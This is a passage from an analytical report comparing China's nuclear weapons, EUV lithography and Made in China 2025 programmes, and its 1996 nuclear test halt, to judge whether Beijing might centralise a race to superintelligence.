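The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even the later date would mean going from prototype to chips in about five years, whereas ASML took 18. The Chinese team has ASML's machines to copy and some of its former engineers, but still struggles to make good enough mirrors.

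A separate project gives some idea of the remaining work. In the autumn of 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair. It produces about 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Commercial machines need several hundred watts. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* reports that the start-up's driving laser has a power of 1,000 watts and that just over 2 per cent of this becomes EUV light. At 2 per cent, a 300-watt source would need:

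300 W ÷ 0.02 = 15,000 W

So the company would need a laser about 15 times as powerful, unless it converted the energy more efficiently. The light source would also have to run reliably for far longer than the 100 hours the company has claimed so far.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be publicising prototypes to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. He says China announced an advanced DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. South Korean chipmakers would lose if China succeeded, but Ahn's point about the DUV machine is fair. The experts' forecast is compatible with the 2030 target, since making a few test chips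 is much easier than mass-producing them cheaply.

China is still trying to catch up in DUV. In July 2026 another Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which are aimed at making 28-nanometre chips, far from the most advanced. State Council-level experts reportedly guided the work (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). China makes about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

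Huawei is also trying to pack transistors more densely by rearranging the circuits, so it doesn't appear to be relying on EUV alone. It hopes this will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but nobody outside Huawei has confirmed that the target is realistic.

### Scoring the two programmes

Neither programme needed AI chips, so the third criterion here covers whatever was scarce at the time, such as money, materials and machine parts.

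| Criterion | Nuclear weapons | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| A named goal | Yes: the leadership decided in 1955 | Yes: working chips by 2028 |
| One command | Yes, from November 1962 | Mostly: the government runs the project and Huawei coordinates it |
| Pooled resources | Yes: other projects came second | Partly: the state gathers parts and expertise, but start-ups raise their own money |
| Pooled staff | Yes, in secret institutes | Largely: thousands of engineers, some under false names, but with many employers |
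| No rivals | Yes | No: several teams work on the light source |

The bomb programme meets all five criteria, though it took almost eight years to come under a single command. The EUV effort clearly fails the last one. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of two teams working on light sources in parallel, and Langdao Silex has raised three rounds of venture capital since October 2025. The company's technology came from a Tsinghua University laboratory, so the state probably paid for much of the early research.

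The EUV project may be a better guide to a Chinese AI programme than the nuclear weapons programme. China had no private nuclear companies in 1955, but it now has many capable technology firms, and the state chose one of them to coordinate its most important chip project. A similar AI programme might put DeepSeek or Huawei in charge of the other laboratories and leave a few competitors in business.

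### What the two cases have in common

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | EUV machines | Superintelligence, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others had built it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreigners refused to supply it | From 1959 | From 2018 | Partly: Washington restricts chips more than knowledge |
| Direct security need | American nuclear threats | Chips for weapons and the economy | Partly: AI that can hack is already a threat |
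| No commercial route | Yes | Largely | No |

Threats and refusals explain the timing of both programmes better than proof that the technology worked. The atomic bomb had existed for nearly ten years when the Taiwan Strait crisis led Mao to decide to build one. The Soviet Union's later refusal to help forced China to build it alone. ASML's first EUV prototype was 17 years old when Washington began trying to keep the technology from China, and China launched its recruitment drive the following year.

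The fourth condition fits EUV less well. ASML earns a lot from these machines, so a commercial route exists. But ASML spent billions of euros over nearly two decades before it had a commercial product, and few Chinese investors would have paid for that. Venture capitalists invested only after years of state-backed research.

Two cases can't show which of these conditions are necessary. But unless a secret programme exists, foreign denial and a security threat do not seem to be enough to make Beijing centralise, since it kept its AI laboratories separate in 2026 despite the chip controls and the scare over Anthropic's Mythos.

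### Why superintelligence is different so far

Nobody has demonstrably built superintelligence, so Chinese planners have no product to take apart and no proof that it can be built. They also can't be sure which approach to fund. The hydrogen bomb team lost about a year to the wrong design, even though it knew that a working design existed.

Private companies such as Alibaba and Z.AI are also already pursuing superintelligence or AGI with their own and their investors' money. They can sell less capable models along the way, whereas nobody could have sold an unfinished atomic bomb. If the state took over these companies, it would have to pay for work that customers and shareholders now fund.

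In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), a paper on a US government project to use AI in science, Li Yan makes a broader case against copying the Manhattan Project. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. Li argues that the atomic bomb required a single breakthrough on specific physics and engineering problems, while AI advances through repeated improvements to data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use in many parts of society. Li thinks that relying on a central platform would probably mean underestimating how decentralised innovation is.

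The article was in English and criticised an American project, so it may not reflect what Li's institute tells the leadership. Some of its objections apply less to China. For instance, Li warns that Trump has limited time in office and that America's electricity grid is old, whereas Xi faces no term limit and China builds power stations quickly. The argument about how AI develops, if correct, would apply equally to both countries. It could be wrong if AI can recursively improve itself, because a single breakthrough might then matter a great deal.

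In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, Burnham and Fixler (2025) also reject the idea of a crash programme, but they think China is applying the Manhattan Project's real lessons to AI. In their view, the American bomb came out of decades of support for basic science and openness to foreign talent. This approach would leave China better prepared for a centralised programme later, but it would also make sense for a country that never intended to start one.

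Matthew Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation gives the main argument for the view that China is racing to AGI. He thinks that anyone who expects the Party to be indifferent to AGI has misunderstood the new whole-nation system, in which the state relies on companies to put breakthroughs to use on a large scale. If he is right, China could be racing to AGI without a project like its nuclear weapons programme. But Beijing would also have less reason to centralise, because it already has a system it thinks will work.

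ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that Xi talked about "two bombs, one satellite" mobilisation in general terms but had not applied it to AGI. Ding said around then that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". His words alone are weak evidence, because he was speaking about AI, where China competes openly, and the chip strategy he oversees included a secret laboratory. The contrast between the two fields is more informative, since the state has hidden and concentrated its work on the chipmaking machines it can't buy but left AI models to companies.

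A government that wanted superintelligence in the late 2030s might make the same choice. An AI programme might have to wait for Chinese chips, as the satellite had to wait for the rocket. But EUV machines would also produce chips for phones, cars and weapons, so Beijing would want them even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

### If an American laboratory got there first

Proof could come suddenly. If an American laboratory visibly built superintelligence, Chinese leaders would know that it was possible and roughly which approach had worked. They would also have an obvious security need, and Washington would probably stop China from using the system. Three of the four conditions would then hold.

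If Americans built superintelligence, Beijing's response might depend on whether a private company or the government had done it. A private company's success would suggest that private companies can do the job, and Beijing might give its own laboratories more money and chips. A government project would set an example of state control and look more like a weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that an American national project aimed at a decisive military advantage could spur China to join an arms race or to deter the United States by threatening sabotage.

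Beijing did not merge its laboratories after Mythos, but superintelligence would be a far greater shock, so that response may be a poor guide.

Beijing might also be too late if it waited for proof. China's first atomic test came almost ten years after Mao's decision, and the EUV project had not made a chip after about six years. But the hydrogen bomb took less than two years from the formal goal to the first test, because the organisation and the scientists were already in place. A Chinese AI programme would start with experienced researchers and working data centres, so its pace would probably be closer to that of the hydrogen bomb project.

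Even two years could be too long if the first superintelligent system could rapidly improve itself. China became a nuclear power 19 years after the United States and still gained a deterrent, but a country that came second in superintelligence might not get the same chance. Leaders who believed this would have reason to centralise before anyone had proved that superintelligence was possible.

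## How China's ambitious industrial targets turned out

China built its atomic bomb in a few secret institutes, and it is trying to build EUV machines in much the same way. For most industries, the leadership instead publishes ambitious targets, and local governments and companies compete to meet them. Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for advanced manufacturing, is a good test of this approach because most of its deadlines have passed.

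### The plan of 2015

China already made more goods than any other country in 2015, but it bought many of its best machines and components abroad. The PRC State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) called Chinese manufacturing "large but not strong". The plan aimed for China to join the world's manufacturing powers by 2025, reach the middle of that group by 2035 and lead it by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Its ten priority sectors included chips, robots, aircraft, ships, railways, electric vehicles and medicines, but not AI.

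The plan's best-known target was for China to supply 40 per cent of its own "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The State Council's targets covered industrial parts and materials in general, though many people take them for chip targets. Shortly before the 2020 deadline, a former industry minister said China still made only about a third of the key components it needed, according to the South China Morning Post.

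The chip targets came a few months after the plan, in the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*. The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into a Manufacturing Superpower, led by a vice-premier, published the roadmap in September 2015. Under its targets, Chinese chip output would meet 49 per cent of domestic demand in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030. The roadmap had more than 250 targets in all, which 48 academics and over 400 industry experts and officials helped set. The government called them non-binding, but a vice-premier endorsed them in public.

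### From Beijing to the provinces

A leading group headed by members of the State Council coordinated the plan, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran the group's office. The State Council told every region to write its own version. It also asked state banks to lend more to manufacturers and told officials to attract private money.

Much of the state's money went through guidance funds, government investment funds meant to attract other investors. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that state investment through these funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Tax breaks for innovation nearly tripled between 2018 and 2022.

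Local officials had good reasons to build too many factories. A new factory improved their chances of promotion and brought their city jobs and tax revenue. If every city built one, the resulting glut would hurt the whole country, but no single mayor could prevent it by choosing not to build.

Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu studied this rivalry using two decades of industrial policy documents from several levels of government. Cities often copied one another's choice of industries, and firms in the cities that copied had lower revenue, profits and productivity, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Some of this gap may exist because poorer cities are more likely to copy. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) also describe "destructive competition" among local governments in *Industrial Policy and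 Technology Linkages*, but warn that systematic research on Chinese industrial policy is only beginning.

Companies had their own reasons to expand. Land and credit were cheap, and a firm that employed many local people could hope for a rescue. But companies could lose this support when officials' priorities changed. Local governments cut subsidies for computer-controlled machine tools when they began to favour robots, and several toolmakers went bankrupt.

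By 2018 the plan had angered Washington, which imposed tariffs on goods from the industries the plan favoured. Beijing then stopped using the plan's name in public but continued the policy under other slogans, with larger subsidies. The leadership can evidently keep pursuing a goal after it stops talking about it, though in this case foreigners could still see the factories and much of the spending.

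### Targets and outcomes

The most detailed scorecard comes from staff at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which urged an American "Manhattan Project-like" effort on AGI. In a report also called *Made in China 2025*, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) compared the roadmap's targets with the latest figures they could find, mostly from 2024 or earlier.

| Industry | Target | Outcome | Result | Source |
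|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric and hybrid vehicles | Sell 3 million Chinese vehicles; hold 80 per cent of the home market by 2025 | 3.5 million sold in 2021; about 91 per cent of the home market in 2024 | Exceeded | Blaugher and colleagues |
| Vehicle batteries | Chinese control of the whole supply chain | Chinese firms strong from raw-material processing to finished batteries | Met | Blaugher and colleagues |
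| Chips | Meet 49 per cent of home demand by 2020 | 16.6 per cent in 2020; about 30 per cent expected by the end of 2025 | Missed | Target: advisory committee; outcome: Blaugher and colleagues |
| Industrial robots | 70 per cent of the home market by 2025 | 52 per cent in the first three quarters of 2024 | Very likely missed | Blaugher and colleagues |
| Airliners | 10 per cent of the home market by 2025 | 7 per cent in 2024 | Probably missed | Blaugher and colleagues |

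The state gave electric-vehicle makers grants, cheap loans and discounted land, and gave buyers tax exemptions and faster registration. From 2015 to 2019, a vehicle needed a Chinese-made battery to qualify for subsidies, which gave Chinese battery makers a protected market while they learned. BYD, a private company, sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024. But the industry built far more capacity than it needed, and most Chinese electric-vehicle and battery companies lose money.

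Chinese robot makers missed their target but almost tripled their share of the home market, from 18 per cent in 2015. China met a goal of having at least one of the world's five largest robot companies, because the appliance maker Midea bought Germany's Kuka in 2016.

The main Chinese airliner, the C919, reached its first customer more than two years late. Its state-owned manufacturer, COMAC, delivered just 13 in 2024, and only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders for the plane. China has spent a decade developing an engine for the C919, but the engine is not yet in commercial use.

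The chip result is harder to judge than it appears from the table. The advisory committee put China's share at 41 per cent in 2015. If the outcome was measured the same way, the share fell by more than half in five years, which is implausible for an industry that was expanding quickly. The committee probably added up the sales of companies that design, make and package chips, which would count the same chip several times. China clearly fell short of its target, but nobody can say by how much without a consistent measure.

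The committee's own numbers also don't fit together. It expected output to rise from $48.3 billion in 2015 to $85.1 billion in 2020, or about 12 per cent a year, but it also wanted the industry's sales to grow by more than 20 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, output in 2020 would have been:

$48.3 billion × 1.2⁵ ≈ $120 billion

That would have met 69 per cent of the expected demand instead of 49 per cent. Two analysts quoted by Blaugher and colleagues said the chip targets needed "highly questionable assumptions". The targets make more sense as a call for effort than as a forecast.

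Blaugher and colleagues think China broadly met its goals in five of the ten sectors. According to NBC Connecticut, the European Chamber of Commerce in China saw clear technological leadership in only three: shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars. The chamber used a stricter standard, since a country can meet its own target without leading the world. Both groups have reasons to stress Chinese success, which makes the failures they report more convincing. The commission advises Congress on threats from China, and the chamber represents companies that compete with subsidised Chinese rivals.

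### What $150 billion bought in chips

The state spent heavily on chips. Its main vehicle is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which takes stakes in chip companies. It has raised money three times:

- 2014: about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion)
- 2019: about 204 billion yuan ($29 billion)
- 2024: 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion)

The 2015 roadmap had recommended second and third rounds of funding, and the state went ahead with the third even though China had missed the 2020 target. By 2024, before the third round, state-led investment in chips since 2014 had passed $150 billion, according to Blaugher and colleagues. The first two rounds account for only about a third of that, and the rest came from other sources, including provincial governments.

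Some public money went to people who could not make chips. In 2017 a group with almost no experience in the industry founded Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) and promised a factory worth 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion). A district government in Wuhan backed them, and HSMC hired a famous former executive of Taiwan's TSMC. It bought an advanced lithography machine but soon pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out in 2020, and the district took over. Early the next year HSMC dismissed its remaining staff without ever starting production.

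Tsinghua Unigroup, part-owned by Tsinghua University, was a much larger failure. The company was the closest thing China had to a national champion in chips. It bought several chip designers with borrowed money and in 2015 tried to buy Micron, an American memory maker, for $23 billion. It defaulted on its bonds in late 2020, and new owners took control after a court-supervised restructuring. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

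The authorities also began investigating the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, in July 2022, and they investigated several managers at the firm that ran its investments. Officials who can direct billions of dollars to a few companies have many opportunities for corruption, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it in a secret AI programme.

The spending also produced real companies. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, became the world's third largest in early 2024, with 6 per cent of global revenue. It has made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei on older lithography machines, though the process is expensive and yields many defective chips. China's share of world capacity for older logic chips, of 28 nanometres and above, rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. Cars and household appliances use many of these chips, but AI training needs much more advanced ones.

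Memory chips are another partial success. Yangtze Memory, which Unigroup helped found in Wuhan in 2016, survived its parent's collapse. ChangXin Memory developed in the inland city of Hefei with local government money. China has cut its dependence on imported memory, but Boullenois and colleagues attribute this partly to foreign companies that moved production to China. Those factories reduce imports without giving China control of the technology.

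China still struggles to produce the machines that make advanced chips. In 2023, Chinese suppliers met less than 10 per cent of domestic demand for equipment used in 14- to 20-nanometre production. A few foreign companies own most of the knowledge needed to build this equipment, and had kept it out of China even before export controls made it harder to obtain.

Chinese chipmakers also lacked the protected home market that battery makers had. Beijing let factories keep using foreign chips because they needed them to make electronics for export. Its 2026 restrictions on Nvidia chips are more like the battery policy, since they reserve customers for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Officials may have concluded from the past decade that subsidies alone were not enough.

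### What economists found

Targeted industries might have grown without the plan, so a scorecard can't show how much of their success the plan caused. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li (2022) tried to estimate the plan's effect using the financial reports of publicly listed companies. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how targeted companies changed after 2015 with how other companies changed over the same years. This method works only if both groups would have followed similar paths without the plan.

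The targeted companies received more subsidies for innovation and spent a larger share of their revenue on research. But Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that they became more productive, and no clear rise in patents. The targeted companies had already been more productive than the others before 2015, according to an SCCEI summary, so simply comparing the two groups would have made the plan look more effective than it was.

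These results are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. The targeted companies got more innovation subsidies but not more subsidies in total, so the study can't show what a large increase in total subsidies would have done. It also leaves out unlisted companies such as Huawei, and it may cover too short a period to capture the benefits of new factories and research.

Panle Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur studied an earlier campaign in shipbuilding, which Beijing made a priority in 2006. China did not publish the full cost, so the economists inferred it. They modelled when a shipyard without subsidies should open, expand, take orders or close, given its costs and the price of ships. After 2006, Chinese yards opened and expanded more than the model predicted, and the economists used the difference to estimate subsidies of 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013.

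The campaign won China a much larger share of the world market, but for each dollar of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders earned only about 18 cents in extra profit. Subsidies for opening new yards were especially wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient firms and left the industry fragmented, with many yards idle when demand fell after the financial crisis. Support for production and for investment in existing yards did better.

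Beijing may have cared more about market share and naval shipbuilding than about profit, and might consider them worth $91 billion. China delivered 53 per cent of the world's ships by tonnage in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 1999, and many of its yards also build for the navy.

The best estimate of the cost across the whole economy comes from the International Monetary Fund. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) used company accounts and the land registry to add up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, which came to about 4 per cent of GDP a year. The exact figure for 2023 was 4.4 per cent, according to the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China’s Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. That is roughly $800 billion in an economy of about $18 trillion.

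Garcia-Macia and colleagues then modelled how these policies move workers and capital between companies. Subsidised firms tend to produce too much, while trade barriers and regulation hold production down elsewhere. They estimate that China therefore gets about 1.2 per cent less output from the same labour and capital than it would without industrial policy. The estimate leaves out the benefit of being able to withstand an American embargo, which is one of Beijing's main reasons for the policy.

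The $8.2 billion national AI fund is about 1 per cent of the annual cost of China's industrial policy, and the latest round of the Big Fund for chips is nearly six times as large. Beijing could therefore afford a far bigger AI programme than any it has announced, but so far it has spent more on chipmaking than on AI models. This is consistent with preparing for a long race to superintelligence, though China would want its own chips anyway.

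### Competition or known technology?

Chinese policy seems to work best when many companies compete to make an existing product more cheaply, as with electric cars and solar panels. SCCEI's *From Made in China to Made by China* finds that the share of China's export value produced inside the country rose between 2007 and 2020, and that private firms led the rise.

However, some of Made in China 2025's greatest successes involved little competition. State organisations completed a satellite navigation system in 2020, landed a rover on Mars in 2021 and finished a space station in 2022, two years late. A state-owned company also dominates high-speed rail. Central control can therefore work, although it can also be slow, as it was at COMAC.

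The successes are more alike in their technology than in how China organised them. Other countries had already built satellite navigation systems, space stations, high-speed trains and electric cars. In rail, foreign companies handed over their designs in return for access to the Chinese market. China has also achieved some firsts, such as bringing back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, but these extended methods that engineers already understood.

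Blaugher and colleagues found that China did worse where progress depended on basic research, as in new materials, or where a few foreign firms guarded their knowledge. AI fits this pattern only partly, since researchers publish many of their methods and Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones. China's industrial strengths would help a great deal if scaling up those methods leads to superintelligence, but much less if it takes a new scientific idea.

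Boullenois and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion for China. They found that Chinese companies gained most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established leader. AI clearly meets the first two conditions, but American companies already lead the industry.

Targets would be a problem for any superintelligence programme. Officials can count cars and robots, and they know what a finished airliner should do, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards superintelligence. Officials would probably set targets for things they could count, such as data centres, and local governments have already built some that stand partly idle. A central programme would have to let scientists decide which research was promising and protect them from officials who wanted quick results.

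A centralised programme would also lack the competition that exposes bad choices. Unigroup collapsed despite its leading position in chips. DeepSeek developed inside an investment firm, and a committee choosing a national AI champion in 2020 would almost certainly have overlooked it.

The shortage of AI chips is a serious argument for centralising. When ten cities subsidise ten carmakers, China wastes money but still gets cars, whereas ten laboratories that each have a tenth of the chips needed for a frontier model may produce only models that lag behind. The worse the shortage, the more Beijing would gain by pooling chips in one laboratory, even at the risk of choosing the wrong one. Beijing would have less reason to take that risk once Chinese factories can make enough advanced chips.

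## How Beijing answered a Western halt to nuclear tests, 1992 to 1996

In the early 1990s, Russia, Britain and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons while China, which was far behind them, was still developing new warheads. China went on testing for almost four years after the last American test. It stopped in July 1996 and two months later signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions.

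### How the others stopped

China had distrusted test bans from the start. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating one in 1958, China had no bomb and assumed they wanted to protect their monopoly, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019). By 1982 China had its own arsenal, and it offered to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and to join talks on further cuts if the superpowers halved their arsenals and permanently stopped all three activities. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts rather than a halving, according to *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros).

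Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985, but the United States did not join it. China gave up atmospheric tests the next year but continued testing underground. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and told the next administration to seek an international ban by 1996.

The table combines Gill and Medeiros's dates with Gallagher's totals.

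| Country | Last test | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | October 1990 | 715 |
| Britain | November 1991 | 45 |
| United States | September 1992 | 1,030 |
| France | January 1996 | 210 |
| China | July 1996 | 46 |

The United States had conducted about 22 tests for every Chinese one. Britain had conducted as few tests as China but had American data.

### China's last tests

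China was in the middle of a series of underground tests when the American moratorium began. Its older missiles stood in silos and used liquid fuel, which made them easier to destroy in a first strike. China wanted solid-fuel missiles on mobile launchers, and these needed smaller warheads with more explosive power for their weight. Its designers also wanted better protection against accidental detonation and were considering missiles that carry several warheads.

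On 5 October 1993 China promised to help conclude a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by 1996, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a report by Zou Yunhua, one of the Chinese negotiators. Talks on the treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. China tested once or twice a year during the talks.

Testing began to cost China aid in 1995, when Japan suspended its grants after a test in May and later froze them for the rest of the year. Some analysts suspected that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. France also drew criticism when it broke its moratorium in September 1995, but after the last French test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

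China had said that it would continue testing until the test ban treaty came into effect. In June 1996, after another test, it agreed to stop when the treaty was signed, The Independent reported. It stopped before the signing, carrying out its last test on 29 July and declaring a moratorium from the next day.

The change of date mattered because the treaty has never come into force, so China would still be free to test if it had kept to its original position. India, Pakistan, Israel and the five recognised nuclear powers must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames the deadlock on China's stubbornness over this condition, though many other countries wanted it too.

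China also made concessions on the treaty's text. It gave up its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which it had wanted for economic development, and stopped insisting that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. France and Britain had also sought a loophole that would let them keep the right to safety tests, according to the Acronym Institute.

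China got part of what it wanted on inspections. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, reports that China wanted each inspection to need approval from two thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes. The treaty requires 30, halfway between that and a simple majority of 26.

China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised that the government would keep promoting ratification, but China still hasn't ratified. Nor has the United States, whose Senate voted against the treaty in 1999. China has said it will ratify as soon as Washington does.

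### Why China stopped

One explanation is that China had the data it needed. On the day of its last test, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) declared that the country had built a "capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), a commentary in The Japan Times, assumed that China signed the test ban treaty because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it suspend tests. The commentary doubted that China would give up testing for good, since its weapons were still unfinished. China had also accepted the 1996 deadline almost three years in advance, so its designers had time to carry out their most important tests.

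However, experts from China's nuclear weapons laboratory and its military complained that the moratorium cut the planned test series short. They expected it to halt or slow work on new designs, including warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. Although China had enough for a deterrent, the other four powers had already mastered these smaller warheads. Weapons designers have reason to exaggerate the harm a ban does to their work, but China had conducted only 46 tests, so their complaint is plausible.

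A second explanation is that China cared about its standing. Gill and Medeiros argue that China, after decades of calling for disarmament, could hardly oppose a treaty with near-universal support in the developing world. *Coercive Engagement*, a study of American policy towards China, calls this "rhetorical entrapment" because other governments held Beijing to its public statements. China also had money at stake. Once it had stopped testing and signed the treaty, Japan opened negotiations on about $5.3 billion in new loans, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants.

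The treaty also bound China's rivals. By Gallagher's account, Chinese leaders believed that the superpowers were coming to share their view that a small arsenal for retaliation is enough. They also hoped that international pressure would force India to sign. Yet a test ban favours whoever has tested most, and the Americans had far more test data and better computers for simulating explosions. The wish to restrain rivals therefore can't explain much of China's decision to sign by itself, except perhaps in India's case.

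In a January 1996 article, "Learning versus adaptation", the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had learned to value security through cooperation or had only adapted, pursuing the same national interests with new tactics. He expected adaptation. According to Gallagher, he predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not commit to a test ban in 1996 if that limited its future weapons.

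China signed eight months later. The prediction was conditional, so it could still be right if China had all the data it wanted, but the experts' complaints suggest it didn't. Gallagher also doesn't think China had learned to see arms control as Americans do. Johnston's later book, *Social States*, examines how international institutions can lead governments to cooperate against their material interests, through imitation, social influence or persuasion. Social influence fits this case best, because a government can want approval without changing its mind about nuclear weapons.

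Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint*, which covers China's policy on spreading nuclear and missile technology to other countries, gives American diplomacy more weight, crediting Washington with a lasting role in making Beijing see the danger. His earlier thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), adds that China treats some of its pledges as political commitments that depend on relations with the United States. American plans for missile defence, for example, made Beijing less willing to cooperate.

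The testing moratorium seems to have held better than those pledges. According to Gallagher, China kept to it after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after Washington withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Beijing still values the credit it gets for the moratorium. China Daily's *Holding the line* (July 2026) marked the thirtieth anniversary by praising China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

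These explanations are compatible. China could stop because it had a working deterrent, and foreign pressure probably led it to stop before its designers had finished.

### How other countries could check

An underground nuclear explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and sends waves through the Earth. Seismologists can locate the explosion by comparing when the waves reach different stations. They can usually tell it from an earthquake, in which rocks slide past each other and produce a different mix of waves. Australian scientists measured China's last test at magnitude 4.3 and estimated its yield at one to five kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

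The treaty's International Monitoring System uses seismic stations and other sensors, such as radioactivity detectors. *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) notes that the system detected three North Korean tests between 2006 and 2013. A country that stopped testing could therefore be fairly confident that its rivals had stopped too.

China did not object in principle to verifying a test ban. It wanted the monitoring system to include satellites, but the United States considered this a needless expense because it already had its own. China worried that a few countries with advanced sensors would have an advantage over everyone else and might use inspections to spy.

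Very small tests are harder to detect, especially if the bomb goes off in a large cavity that muffles the shock. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secret nuclear explosive tests, in a speech quoted by Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*. Another official cited a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nor test site in June 2020. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole step means ten times as much ground motion, so the difference from the 1996 test is:

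10^(4.3 − 2.75) ≈ 35

If the two readings are comparable, the 2020 event shook the ground about 35 times less. The organisation that runs the monitoring system said the data were insufficient to confirm a test, according to a Reuters report relayed in Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020*. China called the accusation "entirely groundless" and an excuse for new American tests, according to TAG24's *China responds to nuclear test allegations from the US*.

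The United States is still trying to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which it set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests. If the accusation is true, China broke its word and gave up less in 1996 than it seemed to, but it still couldn't have hidden a series of full-sized tests.

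### More warheads and no talks

In 2019 Gallagher wrote that China had still not begun a major nuclear build-up. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China's warheads numbered in the low 200s. By early 2026 the estimate was more than 600, and the number could rise above 1,000 by 2030.

The test ban did not prevent this, because it restricts new designs but not the number of copies a country makes of old ones. Johnston argued in the 1990s that China already had the technical capacity to double or triple its forces, and that whether it did so would depend partly on American decisions (*Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009).

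New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States called on China to join a successor. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the United States had a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm because of its enormous arsenal, and told it to talk to Russia.

China's answer fits its position since 1982 that the largest powers must cut their arsenals first, and it also lets China keep building. A government content with a minimal deterrent would not normally triple its arsenal, although it might if it feared that better American missile defences could stop a small retaliatory strike.

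Beijing did accept one limit on the use of AI while its arsenal was growing. In Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China gave up very little by agreeing, since the statement included no inspections and no limits on building AI models, and China is not known to have planned to let a machine make that decision. Gallagher finds that China has historically preferred declarations of intent like this one, while the United States has wanted numerical limits and detailed verification.

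### From nuclear tests to training runs

The main lesson of the test ban for AI is that a country that is behind will probably use its rivals' pause to finish the work it considers essential before it accepts limits itself. If Western laboratories stopped for a few months, Beijing would probably not stop Chinese laboratories.

A shorter delay would also matter more with AI than it did with warheads. Chinese laboratories that are four to seven months behind could catch up within a year if they kept their pace, though they might slow down without new American models to learn from.

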